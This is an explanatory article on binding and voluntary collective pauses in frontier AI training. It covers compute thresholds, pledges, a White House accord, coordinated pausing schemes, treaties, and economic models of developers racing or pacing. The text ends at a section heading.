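# Binding and voluntary collective pauses on frontier AI training

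## What a training pause is, and what makes one binding

A training pause is a temporary stop to the computations that produce new artificial intelligence (AI) models, usually only the most capable ones. The pause is collective when several companies or countries observe it together. Proposals target frontier developers, which are the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) and any state programmes that can train models at or near the best existing capability. Supporters want time to learn how to control such models, and for governments to write rules, before more powerful ones exist. Opponents point to the benefits of AI and to rivals, especially foreign ones, who might continue training.

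The idea of a training pause reached a wide public in March 2023, when thousands of researchers and technology executives signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, for at least six months. The philosopher Juvshik pointed out at the time, in *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*, that no mechanism existed to enforce such a pause. The industry went on training. In November 2026, Anthropic briefly delayed training on its own initiative. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the delay in a sequel to his September essay calling for a slowdown, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

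### What stops when training stops

Chatbots run on neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run is the computation that sets these parameters, either to make a new model or to substantially improve an existing one. Pretraining comes first. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes it as the longest and most expensive stage, in which the model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. Developers then train the model further by fine-tuning it on chosen examples or by using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and its parameters are adjusted according to a score. A pause on pretraining alone would still allow this later training, which can add a good deal of capability.

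A rule about training needs some way to pick out the runs it applies to, preferably before they start. The usual device is a compute threshold: a quantity of arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications), above which the rule applies. A developer can estimate the figure in advance. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Two of the six produce the model's prediction and four work out the correction. So

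C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations. That run would exceed the 10²⁵ at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. It would fall short of the 10²⁶ in SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law for frontier developers. Neither figure stops a run; crossing it only brings duties such as risk assessment and disclosure.

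Compute measures the effort put into training, which is a rough proxy for danger. As methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less compute, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold unless someone lowers it. The alternative is to test models for dangerous capabilities, which measures danger more directly but requires a model that is at least partly trained. The 2023 letter used neither method. It set the limit at models stronger than GPT-4, and nobody can judge with much confidence whether a model will be stronger than GPT-4 before it exists.

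### Stopping a run, holding a model, slowing down

Headlines use "pause" loosely, but in the strict sense a training pause is a temporary stop to a defined class of training runs. Anthropic's 2026 decision to put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, fits that definition, though it covered only one run and, as UA.News reported, smaller-scale research continued. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei gives the reasons. He wrote that Anthropic wanted better security around its model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy and run) and better alignment between the model's behavior and its developers' intentions, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

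A release delay keeps a finished model away from customers and from anyone who would misuse it. Anthropic had also done this, holding back its model Mythos from February to June, by Amodei's account in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary hostile to the company. During a release delay, the developer can still use the model in-house, for instance to write code and run experiments for its successor, so capability inside the company may keep rising while the public sees nothing new. A training pause holds up work on the next model but lets the developer keep selling and launching products. Anthropic kept its existing products on sale and launched two more on 9 November, the month the postponed run should have begun.

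Pacing means slowing the growth of capability without stopping it. Anthropic adopted a small version of this. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

Dario Amodei does not want a general pause. He wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an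 international slowdown. Their difference over tactics stems from a disagreement about how long the safety work will take. If a year or so is enough, a leading country could finish the work before others catch up. Lifland thinks it needs many years, and no country has a lead that long.

### Three questions for any commitment

When people call a commitment "binding", they may mean any of three things, which are worth assessing separately because a commitment can be strong on one and weak on another. The first is whether it creates a legal duty. A contract, statute, court order or treaty can do so, whereas a pledge is only a public promise. The second is whom the commitment covers. The third is what follows a breach, which could be nothing, embarrassment, damages, a fine or an order to stop.

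No law or contract required Anthropic's delay, which covered only that company, and abandoning it would have done some harm to the company's reputation but carried no other penalty. Anthropic also decides when the delay ends, and Amodei warned that he would extend it if progress on security was unsatisfactory by January. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when the run starts. That is a fair complaint, but the same piece partly answers it. Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in its S-1, the registration document that a US company files before it first sells shares to the public, and a false statement there carries legal risk. So although securities law gives Anthropic no reason to pause, it gives the company a strong reason not to lie about having done so.

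A conditional pledge adds a trigger. A well-known example is in OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles. OpenAI commits to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and gives a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years as a typical trigger. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) objects that there are no criteria for what counts as value-aligned or close. On his reading, this is a bigger problem than the risk that OpenAI might change its standard later, and it would make a breach hard even to recognise.

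Other conditional pledges depend on what rivals do. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic promised to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed the promise on the ground that one rival never will. The condition spares a company from stopping alone, but it also means that one refusal releases everybody. Every company in the industry could make such a pledge and keep training without breaking it.

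### An accord of "believe" and "should"

An agreement signed by rival companies and a head of government can look binding even when its wording creates no duty. In September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. The accord's central sentence begins "we believe each company should implement" and goes on to describe four layers of controls and audits.

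A useful test for such wording comes from CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investments for national security risks. By law, its agreements with companies to reduce those risks must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a Homeland Security Newswire article by a writer whose team negotiated such agreements, says any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from one, because nobody could prove that a company had breached a term that relied on either word. "Will" and "shall" create commitments that can be checked. According to the article, "will" appears in the accord only at the end, where the companies promise to meet regularly about standards and best practices.

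The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a line in which the companies say they are "committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it. This is a promise, not just a recommendation, but it falls short of a duty because it carries no penalty and nobody has a right to enforce it. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the White House's SI Force (for "super intelligence") has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The deadline makes the promise easier to check, but the government would need to back it with a statute or a contract to create a duty, and the accord is neither.

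Even if all four layers worked perfectly, they would not stop a company from starting its largest training run. The layers are internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the other three.

### From a failed test to a resumed run

For a commitment that would stop training, the most fully worked design is *Coordinated pausing*, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published in 2023. Its trigger is a test result, where other proposals use a date or a quantity of compute. Felstead sets out the five steps:

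1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses all further training and fine-tuning of that model. The developer also pauses the development and deployment of similar models and withholds related research from publication.
3. The other developers receive notice of the failure. They too pause work on similar models and publish no related research.
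4. During the pause, researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put adequate precautions in place.
5. Developers resume the paused work only if it meets certain safety thresholds.

Suppose company A finds that its half-trained model can competently help with a cyberattack on a power grid. A halts the run, and the other companies hear of it. Company B must now halt work on its own model if it is similar to A's, even if B's model has not failed any tests. Both companies wait while researchers establish what the capability is and which safeguards contain it, and both resume once they meet the threshold for doing so. The definition of "similar" determines how widely the pause applies, and the level of the threshold determines how long it lasts. A company that is losing money during the pause will want to interpret both in its own favour.

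Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. The steps are the same in each, but the reason a developer has to follow them differs.

When pausing is voluntary, developers have not promised to pause and no law requires them to. A company whose model fails a test faces only public pressure to stop.

A pausing agreement is a contract among developers to have a third party run the tests, notify each other of failures, and pause certain research and development until they reach the safety thresholds. The contract creates a legal duty, at least if it is lawful, but it may violate US antitrust law as an agreement among competitors to restrict output. A signatory that kept training during a pause could face a claim in court. A court order that halted the run in time would be more useful than damages of any size, because damages awarded after the run has finished would leave the model in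 existence.

With a mutual auditor, each developer signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, who tests all the frontier models they develop. Each agrees to pause when the auditor reports that a model has failed, whether the model is its own or another company's. Rivals therefore don't have to judge each other's models. Because the developers have no contract with each other, only the auditor can sue if one of them breaks its promise, unless the contracts expressly give the other developers rights.

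Legislation or regulation can require a pause. The requirement applies to every developer within the jurisdiction, including those that would not have agreed to it. A developer that breaches it faces whatever penalties the law provides. The requirement also removes the antitrust difficulty, because a developer that pauses to comply with the law does not violate antitrust law.

In this scheme, the pausing agreement is the first step that creates a legal duty to pause, and only pausing requirements cover unwilling companies. A pause under an agreement can therefore be strict but cover few companies. A contract with ruinous penalties and three signatories is more binding than a pledge by ten companies, but it may restrain less training.

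Statutes also differ in what they stop. In early December 2026, Congress was considering three frontier AI bills, none of them yet law. Hashim and colleagues report that each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require official approval before the release of an advanced model. This binding rule on releases resembles Amodei's proposal to model AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would allow the government to regulate the pace of development before release. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation hold developers to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on inputs to development such as computing power. A limit of zero growth would amount to a pause, but the draft would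 not require the center to set one.

### A treaty that all its members obey

A national statute can cover every developer in a country without restricting developers elsewhere. Juvshik pointed out in 2023 that federal regulation in the United States would not prevent China or Japan from continuing their own AI programmes. A treaty can cover more countries, but it generally binds only the states that join, which must then pass and enforce laws for the companies on their territory.

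Suppose ten countries have the chips, electricity and engineers for frontier training. Eight of them sign a treaty that forbids any training run above 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors visit data centres, a tribunal hears complaints, and breaches bring heavy sanctions. All eight comply for five years. Meanwhile, developers in the other two countries train at 10²⁷ operations, then at 10²⁸. They have broken no rule, because their countries never signed. The inspectors have no right to enter their data centres, and the tribunal has no case to hear. The most capable models in the world keep getting more capable, even though the treaty is binding on its parties and all of them obey it.

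The frontier of AI depends on the fastest developer still training, whereas total pollution depends on every polluter. If eight of ten equal polluters halve their emissions, the total falls by 40 per cent. If a treaty binds eight of ten AI developers, and the eight include the leaders, it delays the frontier by roughly as long as the other two need to catch up. Amodei estimates that US companies' lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. On that estimate, if only American developers paused, and all of them complied, Chinese developers would set the frontier within about a year.

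A pause faces a participation problem, which is getting every relevant actor to join, and a compliance problem, which is getting those who joined to keep their word. Both grow out of free riding, which means benefiting from other people's restraint without exercising any yourself. Juvshik explains it with a city subway. Everyone gains if everyone pays, but each rider gains a little more by not paying, provided that most others do. A country that signs a pause and trains in secret is free riding. So is a holdout, a country that declines to sign in order to gain while others stop. Both may pose the same danger to everyone else, but only the signatory has broken the law, so tools for catching and punishing violations don't work on holdouts. To bring in a holdout, the members need to reward joining, penalize staying out, or find some legal power over a state that never agreed.

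Intrusive inspections and heavy penalties improve compliance, but they also give a hesitant government more reason not to join. The Paris Agreement on climate change made the opposite trade-off. Almost every state joined, but the treaty doesn't oblige them to meet their emissions targets, so missing one is not a breach. Juvshik calls the agreement voluntary, though it does oblige its parties to set targets and report on them.

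Signing a treaty also doesn't bind a government permanently, because most arms-control treaties allow a party to withdraw after a period of notice. If a pause treaty had the same provision, a government that wanted to resume training could announce its withdrawal, wait out the notice period, and start the run without ever having violated the treaty.

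## Why a developer gains when its rivals pause

A developer that keeps training while its rivals pause benefits from the safer AI that their caution makes possible, and it also gets ahead of them. It therefore gains more than the fare dodger in Juvshik's subway example, who saves a few dollars and takes nothing from the other passengers. In the spring of 2023, OpenAI continued to roll out GPT-4 even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted to being "a little bit scared" of the technology and the company called for regulation in April.

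### Two developers and one market

The numbers in the following table are invented for illustration. Developers A and B compete for a market worth 100. They split it evenly if both train or both pause. If only one trains, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. Each training run also lowers both developers' expected payoffs by 30, because an accident at either company would hurt both. Each cell gives A's payoff first, then B's.

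| | B pauses | B trains |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 50, 50 | −20, 60 |
| **A trains** | 60, −20 | −10, −10 |

If B pauses, A gets 60 by training and 50 by pausing. If B trains, A loses 10 by training and 20 by pausing. A is 10 better off training in either case, and so is B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both train and lose 10, although each would have gained 50 if both had paused.

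A gains 10 by training because it wins an extra 40 of the market and takes on 30 of expected harm. The same decision leaves B 70 worse off, which A has no reason to count. If the expected harm to A were above 40, A would do better to pause whatever B did. The dilemma therefore depends on how much of the market goes to the faster developer and how much of the expected harm falls on the developer that creates it.

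Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?* that each company can slow itself but not the others, so one that stops alone risks losing its position and years of effort without making anyone safer. Amodei (2026) describes the situation similarly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he says a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His September essay sets out three steps, but he committed Anthropic to taking only the first unilaterally. That step lets outside evaluators work inside the company and doesn't slow anything. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found the same position in the company's share prospectus. On his reading, Anthropic would wait for the whole industry to move before taking the other steps, and it told investors that it would lose to rivals if it failed to automate its own research. Anthropic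 has since delayed one training run unilaterally, so the position is not absolute.

### The price of one more month

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds a model that quantifies the prize and the danger. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Gan discloses that he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, and then checked the output himself.

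In the model, several identical developers pass through a takeoff period that starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5 per cent, and customers get the rest. A developer that does more capability research finishes sooner but creates more danger, because safety knowledge accumulates over time and a faster developer reaches each level of capability knowing less about how to control it. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out the value of all of them.

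Gan sums the danger over the whole period as a cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of about 1.39 corresponds to 75 per cent. The value of a month, V, is how much one more month of delay lowers H, so a V of 1 per cent means a reduction of 0.01. V can be negative because delay adds months in which dangerous models are running. If safety research produced no new knowledge, slowing down would only lengthen that exposure. In Gan's main scenario, V is positive and is higher at faster research speeds.

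A developer keeps adding delay until the loss from another month exceeds the benefit. Gan calls that loss the hurdle. Under a common rule, all the developers slow down together, so nobody's place in the race changes. The only loss comes from waiting a month longer for the payoff, and it equals the monthly discount rate, r. The industry accepts the extra month if its value, V, is at least r.

Now let one of N level developers consider the same month by itself.

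1. The delay lowers the hazard at only one of the N frontiers. The developer counts a benefit of V/N, where a common rule counts V.
2. Waiting costs it r, as before.
3. It falls behind. Gan assumes that each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much the contest rewards speed. At the margin, a month's delay then lowers a developer's chance p of winning by κp(1 − p). With p = 1/N, the loss is κ(N − 1)/N².
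4. Every surviving developer has a business worth B, and the winner gets a prize Π as well, so each expects B + Π/N. Multiplying the lost chance by Π and dividing by this stake gives a proportional loss of κ(N − 1)π/N. Here π = Π/(Π + NB), the prize's share of the value of the whole industry.

The developer accepts the month only if V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying through by N gives the racing hurdle:

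V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan assumes three developers, a discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. With these values, arriving early helps but isn't decisive. A developer a full year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize. A month's delay cuts a developer's chance of winning from 33.3 to about 31.7 per cent, which reduces its expected stake by 2.5 per cent. Discounting raises the loss to 2.75 per cent. Since the developer counts only a third of the hazard, the month has to be worth three times that loss, or 8.25 per cent, which Gan rounds to 8.3.

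Under a common rule, the hurdle is 0.25 per cent. Under racing, it is 8.25 per cent, or 33 times as high. Of this, 0.25 percentage points come from discounting, 0.5 from the uncounted hazard, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

With these hurdles, Gan calculates how fast the three developers would go.

| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
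|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the best pace for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A research share of 0.06 per cent is close to a pause. The takeoff still finishes because Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do, so it grows nearly 3,000-fold over 69 months. The last row is nearer to most proposals for a temporary halt. If everyone observes a year of extra time, risk falls by 28 percentage points, compared with 69 under the unlimited rule.

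The share of the gap due to commercial rivalry depends on which cause is removed first, because rivalry and developers' failure to count all the hazard from their own research multiply each other. Removing rivalry first eliminates 63 of those points, which is nearly all of the gap. If developers first count all the hazard from their own research, removing rivalry afterwards accounts for only 39 per cent of the gap. Gan's average over both orders is 65 per cent.

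### Breaking a pledge, and keeping one alone

In this model, developers would not keep a pledge to follow the common pace. At that pace, another month of delay avoids a hazard of 0.25 per cent. A developer that finished a month sooner would count only a third of the added hazard, about 0.08 per cent, and gain 2.75 per cent.

Gan's formulas also cover a larger breach, in which one developer raises its research share from 0.06 to 3.1 per cent while the other two keep the pledge. That developer would finish about 32 months before them. Its chance of the prize would rise from one in three to about 85 per cent, and the industry's risk of catastrophe from 6 to about 16 per cent. Even after allowing for that risk, the value of its stake would rise by about 70 per cent, while the other two would lose nearly half the value of theirs.

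Gan also examines the reverse case, in which one developer restrains itself and the two others choose freely. Without any restraint, all three would spend 50 per cent on research and the risk would be 75 per cent.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk when one developer is restrained | Risk when the same limit binds all | Portion of the common rule's benefit achieved |
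|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Restraint by one developer does some good here, partly because its rivals slow down too. A developer at 0.06 per cent has almost left the contest, so each of the others has one serious competitor instead of two. But Gan finds that when the prize is small compared with the value of the businesses, rivals respond to modest restraint by speeding up.

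The restrained developer loses while its rivals gain. In the first row, its chance of the prize falls from one in three to just over 1 per cent. Under Gan's payoff formula, its stake loses about a fifth of its value, even though all three companies are more likely to survive, and each rival's stake roughly doubles in value.

A small example is Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos for four months, which by Amodei's estimate, quoted in Tech Trenches, probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This was a release delay, and the estimate comes from the company that wants credit for it, but Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Leads may matter more now that models help to build their successors, because a developer that delays its next model also delays a better research tool. METR, a non-profit that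 evaluates AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Rules about safety work don't remove the incentive to hurry, a point Gan applies to the White House accord. If every developer in the model had to spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety, the racing developers would raise capability research to 75 per cent. Risk would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent if a common rule also set the pace. Making the accord's four layers legally binding would still leave each company free to choose its speed.

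### A fourth competitor

Adding a developer makes each of the existing ones less willing to wait, because there is one more rival to take the prize from and each developer counts a smaller share of the hazard. With the prize fixed at three times the value of one business, the hurdle is 5.0 per cent a month for two developers, 8.3 per cent for three and 10.6 per cent for four. Two developers would spend 11 per cent of their compute on research, while four would spend 95 per cent, the most that the fixed safety share allows. The probability of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two developers and 81 per cent with four.

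These figures assume that, at a given pace, the industry is equally dangerous however many developers it has. If each new developer adds its own danger, the effect of more developers on speed is less clear. The part of the hurdle that comes from the contest is then highest with three developers, and each developer may do less research as the field grows. In every case Gan calculated, total risk still rises as the number of developers goes from one to five, because there are more places where something could go wrong.

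### How much the inputs decide

The figures of 18 months, 75 per cent and three companies come from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for domestic regulation. The group offered the numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Gan also presents them as a scenario, so his 69 months and 6 per cent are not forecasts of what a common rule would achieve.

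Gan's value for the strength of the contest, κ, is even weaker evidence, because he assumed that racing developers put half their compute into research and then chose the κ that makes them do so. His result shows that if developers believe the danger is this large and race at that speed anyway, impatience and the uncounted hazard explain only 0.75 of the 8.3 per cent. It can't show that competition causes them to race at that speed, because he assumed the speed from the start.

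Developers may simply believe that the danger is smaller. At a full-speed risk of 25 per cent, a common rule still lowers the risk to 3.8 per cent, but the contest explains less than half of the gap on average. Below about 11.8 per cent, developers would exceed the assumed 50 per cent even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 per cent. Unlike his model, those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so the comparison is loose. Still, a developer that shares the typical researcher's view may keep training even without a prize for winning.

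The payoff leaves out customer revenue, which probably makes slowing down look worse for a developer than it is. Chips that stop doing research can earn money by serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at most 27 per cent of its computing budget on serving customers in the first half of 2026. That $2.4 billion supported $16.3 billion of revenue, and the company says that customers want more computing than it can supply. The omission also explains why the developers in Gan's safety example, who spend 25 per cent on safety and 75 per cent on research, spend nothing on serving customers.

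Restraint may benefit a developer in other ways. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but argues that responsible practices attract recruits and that rivals copy a practice once they start losing candidates over it. He adds that this works best for the company in the lead, which gives a cautious developer a reason to stay ahead.

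Each developer in the model also picks one research share and keeps it throughout, so it can't respond to what its rivals do. According to Gan, firms can adjust in Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh's two-firm model, which rules out perpetual racing when the risk is high. Gan's model also leaves out foreign developers, and Gan covers verified restraint between two countries in a separate paper.

### If every finding were public

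If every developer immediately published each capability finding, which Gan calls the ideal form of open source, the incentive to race would disappear without any limit on speed. All developers would work from the same frontier and finish together, so nobody could gain a head start.

A shared frontier would also remove the uncounted hazard. A developer with a private frontier keeps all the time its extra research saves but counts only a third of the danger. When three developers share a frontier, each developer's extra research saves only a third as much time, so the benefit is back in proportion to the danger it counts. Each developer then stops where V = r, as it would under a common rule, and average research falls to the same 0.06 per cent.

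Publication falls short in practice because a company that publishes after a delay keeps a head start for that long, and one that holds back part of its research has a private reason to hurry. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, an effect Gan leaves out. The result depends on every developer taking part, since one that published alone would be giving its work to competitors who returned nothing. Openness about capabilities can also be dangerous in itself. Under Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme, developers would instead withhold research related to a dangerous capability.

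AI Futures Project proposes a partial version of a collective pause. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 5 per cent at first and 25 per cent later, on safety research, and publish the results and most of the code. A company that used this compute for capability work would therefore be sharing the benefits with every competitor. This would reduce the regulator's need to judge which research counts as safety research, which the group thinks would be very hard. However, companies might keep their production code out of experiments they had to publish, which could make the safety research less useful.

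### Money already committed

Companies have borrowed, built and signed contracts in pursuit of the prize that Gan represents with a symbol in an equation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a January 2026 passage in which Amodei wrote of "literally trillions of dollars per year" and called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would struggle to restrain it at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should police itself and calls the race for market share and investors' cash "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". Rosenbacke and colleagues add that much of the money cannot be recovered, and they think financial pressure will keep the companies from slowing down. Investors have paid for data centres in the expectation of rapid progress, and the contracts still to come depend on the same expectation.

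The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports two of the company's spending commitments. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. It also agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready.

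Anthropic redacted the total of its computing commitments. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report, based on an earlier confidential prospectus, that they come to at least $518 billion over a decade, with about 80 per cent non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that customers have made no matching promise and can leave at any time. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the hardware arrives. Anthropic's annualised second-quarter revenue was about $46 billion.

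A pause doesn't increase a developer's fixed computing bills. Anthropic would owe SpaceXAI the same $3.1 billion whether it used the chips to train a new model or to serve customers, and serving customers would bring in money sooner as long as demand exceeds supply. But these commitments make a company vulnerable to losing revenue, as it would if it paused alone for long enough that its products fell behind and its customers left.

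Anthropic's five deals also make a collective pause expensive. If every developer stopped, none would lose customers to a faster rival, but Anthropic would still have to more than double its revenue to cover the deals, using models that had stopped improving. It might manage this by selling existing models more widely. If it doubted that it could, it would have reason to oppose a binding pause on the whole industry as well as a voluntary one of its own.

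Investors have so far shown little alarm at a short delay. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on 30 November, the day Amodei wrote about the postponed training run. Tech Trenches cautions that the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which obliged some funds to buy it. Anthropic had also disclosed the delay in its October filing. A six-week delay to one run, with every product still on sale, would hardly threaten the revenue that pays for the chips.

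## When rivals might hold back without a law

A disaster at one AI developer could end the profits of them all, so even a developer that cared only about its shareholders would have reason to fear a race. That fear might restrain rivals without a law, provided they can see and respond to what the others do. A voluntary pledge on speed would not hold in Gan's model, but developers in that model cannot respond to their rivals as real companies can. In the earlier example of two developers, A earned 60 by training while B paused. If B starts training as soon as A does, A can no longer get the 60 and has to choose between 50, if both pause, and −10, if both train.

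The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, work out when this reasoning holds.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In the model, two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A safety threshold marks how much capability existing safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. While both firms stay at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Once either goes above it, both face a yearly risk of disaster, which may grow the further capability exceeds the threshold. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

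The hazard depends only on the more capable firm, so if a firm slows down while an equally capable rival keeps racing, nobody is safer. A pause above the threshold also doesn't remove the danger immediately, because existing models stay dangerous until safety catches up.

When a firm progresses at full speed, its own profits rise at a rate α and its rival's fall at a smaller rate β. If both race, each firm's profits grow by α − β a year. If both pace, which here means moving at speed g along the safety threshold, each firm's profits grow by only g(α − β) a year, but there is no risk of disaster.

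Suppose both firms start level, exactly on the threshold, and the hazard above it is a constant λ. With a discount rate of r, the comparison takes three steps:

1. If both pace forever, each firm is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times its current yearly profit.
2. If both race forever, each is worth 1/(r + λ − (α − β)) times its current yearly profit. The hazard acts as an addition to the discount rate, because each future year's profit arrives only if no disaster has happened first.
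3. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when r − g(α − β) ≤ r + λ − (α − β), which simplifies to λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

If safety advances half as fast as a racing firm (g = 0.5) and α − β is 0.10 a year, profits grow by 10 per cent a year when firms race and 5 per cent when they pace. Both firms then do better by pacing if the hazard is at least 5 per cent a year, whatever the discount rate.

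### Three levels of danger

Even if both firms would do better by pacing, each might still race because it expects the other to. Whether racing can persist depends on a separate cutoff, (1 − g)α. Suppose a firm on the threshold has a small lead over a rival that always races. If the firm paces for a short time t, it avoids a hazard of λt but has (1 − g)t less capability afterward, which lowers its later profits by a fraction of about α(1 − g)t. The rival races either way, so β doesn't affect the choice. The firm gains from the short slowdown if λ is greater than (1 − g)α.

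The table uses invented values of α = 0.20, β = 0.10, g = 0.5 and r = 0.15, which put the two cutoffs at 5 and 10 per cent a year. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither firm can do better by changing only its own.

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Value if both race (years of current profit) | Value if both pace | Which strategies are in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5 | 10 | Racing only |
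| 8% | 7.7 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| 15% | 5 | 10 | Pacing only |

At a 3 per cent annual risk of disaster, either firm would abandon a joint slowdown, because it can secure the payoff from racing whatever its rival does. Yet that annual risk adds up to a 26 per cent chance of disaster within ten years. The firms accept it because, in the model, they consider only the profits they would lose. Fudenberg and Koh point out that a joint slowdown would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of the harm to everyone else.

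At 8 per cent, pacing can sustain itself. If one firm gets ahead, the other races to catch up while the leader decides how long to continue before waiting. The threat that both firms will race forever once either speeds up can also sustain pacing. Since each firm sees the other's progress immediately, a firm that speeds up gains no lead, and its value falls from 10 to 7.7.

At 15 per cent, racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm with a lead would rather wait at the safety threshold for a while, even against a rival that never slows down.

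Faster safety research allows more capability without danger and reduces the growth that firms give up by pacing. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall from 5 and 10 per cent to 2 and 4 per cent.

A voluntary pause is easier to sustain early, before capability gets far ahead of safety. With the table's numbers and a hazard of 8 per cent, two evenly matched firms would stop for up to about 2.3 years to let safety catch up. If that took longer, they would race, because pausing would mean giving up growth while their existing models still exposed them to disaster.

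Firms that cooperate out of self-interest may not choose the safest arrangement. Fudenberg and Koh find cases in which both firms earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing along the threshold.

### The value of a secret lead

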